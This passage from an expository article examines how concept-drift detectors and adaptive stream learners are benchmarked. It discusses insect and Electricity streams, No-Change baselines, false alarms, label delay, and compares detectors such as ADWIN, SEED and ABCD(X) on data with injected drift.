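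A check on two species confirmed that temperature mattered. Random forests trained separately for each of six temperatures averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 84% for a single forest trained on all of them. The gap was 20 percentage points at 24 °C. Old examples from other temperatures can therefore reduce accuracy, so a method that forgets them or switches models could improve it.

No-Change scored between 16% and 42% on the six-class streams, far below the adaptive random forest's 64% to 80%. Repeated labels are therefore much less of a problem than in the Electricity data, but they still occur more often than chance on some streams. Independent labels would repeat only 17% of the time with six equally common classes, and No-Change scored 38% or more on three of the five balanced streams.

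Because the dates of the changes are known, these streams also show that accuracy is a poor measure of detection. On one stream with five abrupt changes, Naive Bayes was right 50.8% of the time without a detector. Its accuracy was 60.4% with DDM, which raised five alarms, and 66.0% with STEPD, which raised 28. STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with overall accuracy, found all five changes but also raised alarms while the concept was stable. EWMA, another error-based detector, raised 90 alarms, and accuracy was still 65.4%.

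The last stream contains all the recorded insects, in 24 classes and in random order, so it should have no drift. ADWIN still raised 237 alarms on it, and naive Bayes's accuracy was 49.9% with ADWIN and 46.0% without it. Repeated labels can't easily explain this gain, since No-Change scored only 13%. False alarms can apparently improve a poorly fitting model for other reasons too.

Souza and colleagues rearranged the examples, and they acknowledge that some people may call the streams "semi-real" for that reason. The streams also have no timestamps, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a model could have finished updating before the next insect arrived.

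### Estimating drift in 55 recorded streams

Diao and colleagues kept the original time order and looked for variety instead. They collected streams with at least 5,000 examples and excluded the poker-hand data, which they considered meaningless for this purpose. Because the true drifts are unknown, they estimated them with a set of existing detectors. In 80% of the streams, the detectors found that more than 10% of windows had drifted from a neighbouring window.

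Estimating drift with detectors makes the benchmark partly circular, because the estimates are only as good as the detectors. As a check, the researchers ran the detectors on SEA streams with 3, 7 and 15 changes. The estimated amount of real drift rose with the number of changes, but it was only 2.3 times as high with 15 changes as with 3. The estimates may be good enough to rank streams roughly by how much they drift, but they cannot give the dates needed to score a new detector.

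The benchmark is more useful for comparing learners. On the Electricity data, models had to predict two weeks of prices before they could learn from the labels, so they could not use the label from the previous half-hour. The adaptive random forest was the most accurate of ten methods, but it reached only 75.0%, compared with 88.3% in the earlier 11-stream comparison, where labels arrived immediately. Part of the gap may be because the forest had only five trees here. The ten methods did not include a No-Change baseline.

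### Adding known drift to real data

For their 2026 comparison of detectors, Cerqueira and colleagues added known changes to shuffled recorded datasets. They used four kinds of change, each in an abrupt and a gradual version, and ran 50 trials for each dataset and kind. The table shows the results for abrupt changes as average F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts detected. ADWIN and SEED track errors, while ABCD(X) uses only the inputs.

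| Change | Kind of drift | ADWIN | SEED | ABCD(X) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop examples in which one feature is above its median | Virtual | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Drop some examples of one class | Label shift | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Rearrange the features | Virtual and real | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Relabel one class as another | Real | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

ABCD(X) failed completely on the relabelled classes, as any input-only detector must when the drift is purely real. It also missed nearly all the virtual drift in the first row, even though half of one feature's range had disappeared. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that only rearranged features.

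The detectors' ranking on SEA and two other generators was broadly similar to that on the altered real data. Synthetic streams may therefore be more useful for comparing detectors than Diao and colleagues found them to be for comparing learners. When Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the relabelling test on the Electricity data with five classifiers, the ranking was largely stable, but Page–Hinkley's score varied with the classifier, from 0 with an adaptive random forest to 0.78 with a boosted ensemble.

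Shuffling removes the runs of repeated labels that reward random alarms, but it also breaks up the runs of errors that often occur in real streams. A detector that assumes independent errors may flag such a run as drift, so false-alarm rates on shuffled data are probably too low. The framework also assumes that every label arrives immediately.

### What a test of adaptation needs

A test of adaptation should keep the data in its original time order, but one recording contains only one sequence of changes. Souza and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Žliobaitė to rearrange a stream into several versions while keeping neighbouring examples together. Testing a method on these versions would show whether its success depends on exactly when the changes came.

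Labels in a test should arrive as late as they would in use. An electricity trader learns each price within half an hour, but as Almeida and colleagues point out, nobody would label each patch of forest as soon as the model had classified it. Delay also makes repeating the last known label less accurate. In the invented stream where labels repeat 90% of the time, a label from ten steps earlier matches the current one only 55% of the time. The Electricity data have a daily cycle, so a fair baseline with a day's delay would repeat the label from the same time the day before.

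The most informative baseline for a drift detector is the same learner with the same number of alarms at random times. If the detector beats this baseline, the advantage must come from the timing of its alarms. A static model is also necessary, to show whether the stream requires any updating, as is a model that learns without forgetting, to show whether the stream requires forgetting.

The test should also measure how much computing time the updates take. In the experiments by Diao and colleagues, the adaptive forest made 22 fewer errors per 1,000 predictions on the Electricity data than a single decision tree, but processed examples about 830 times more slowly.

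Many stream tests also limit memory by not letting methods store past examples. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, argue that this rule is outdated. The largest of their 24 test streams has 581,012 examples, which an ordinary computer can easily store. Their method keeps the whole history and, each time it builds a new tree, leaves out old examples only in regions where the labels have changed. It outperformed most of the methods they compared it with, but a test that prohibited storage would have excluded it.
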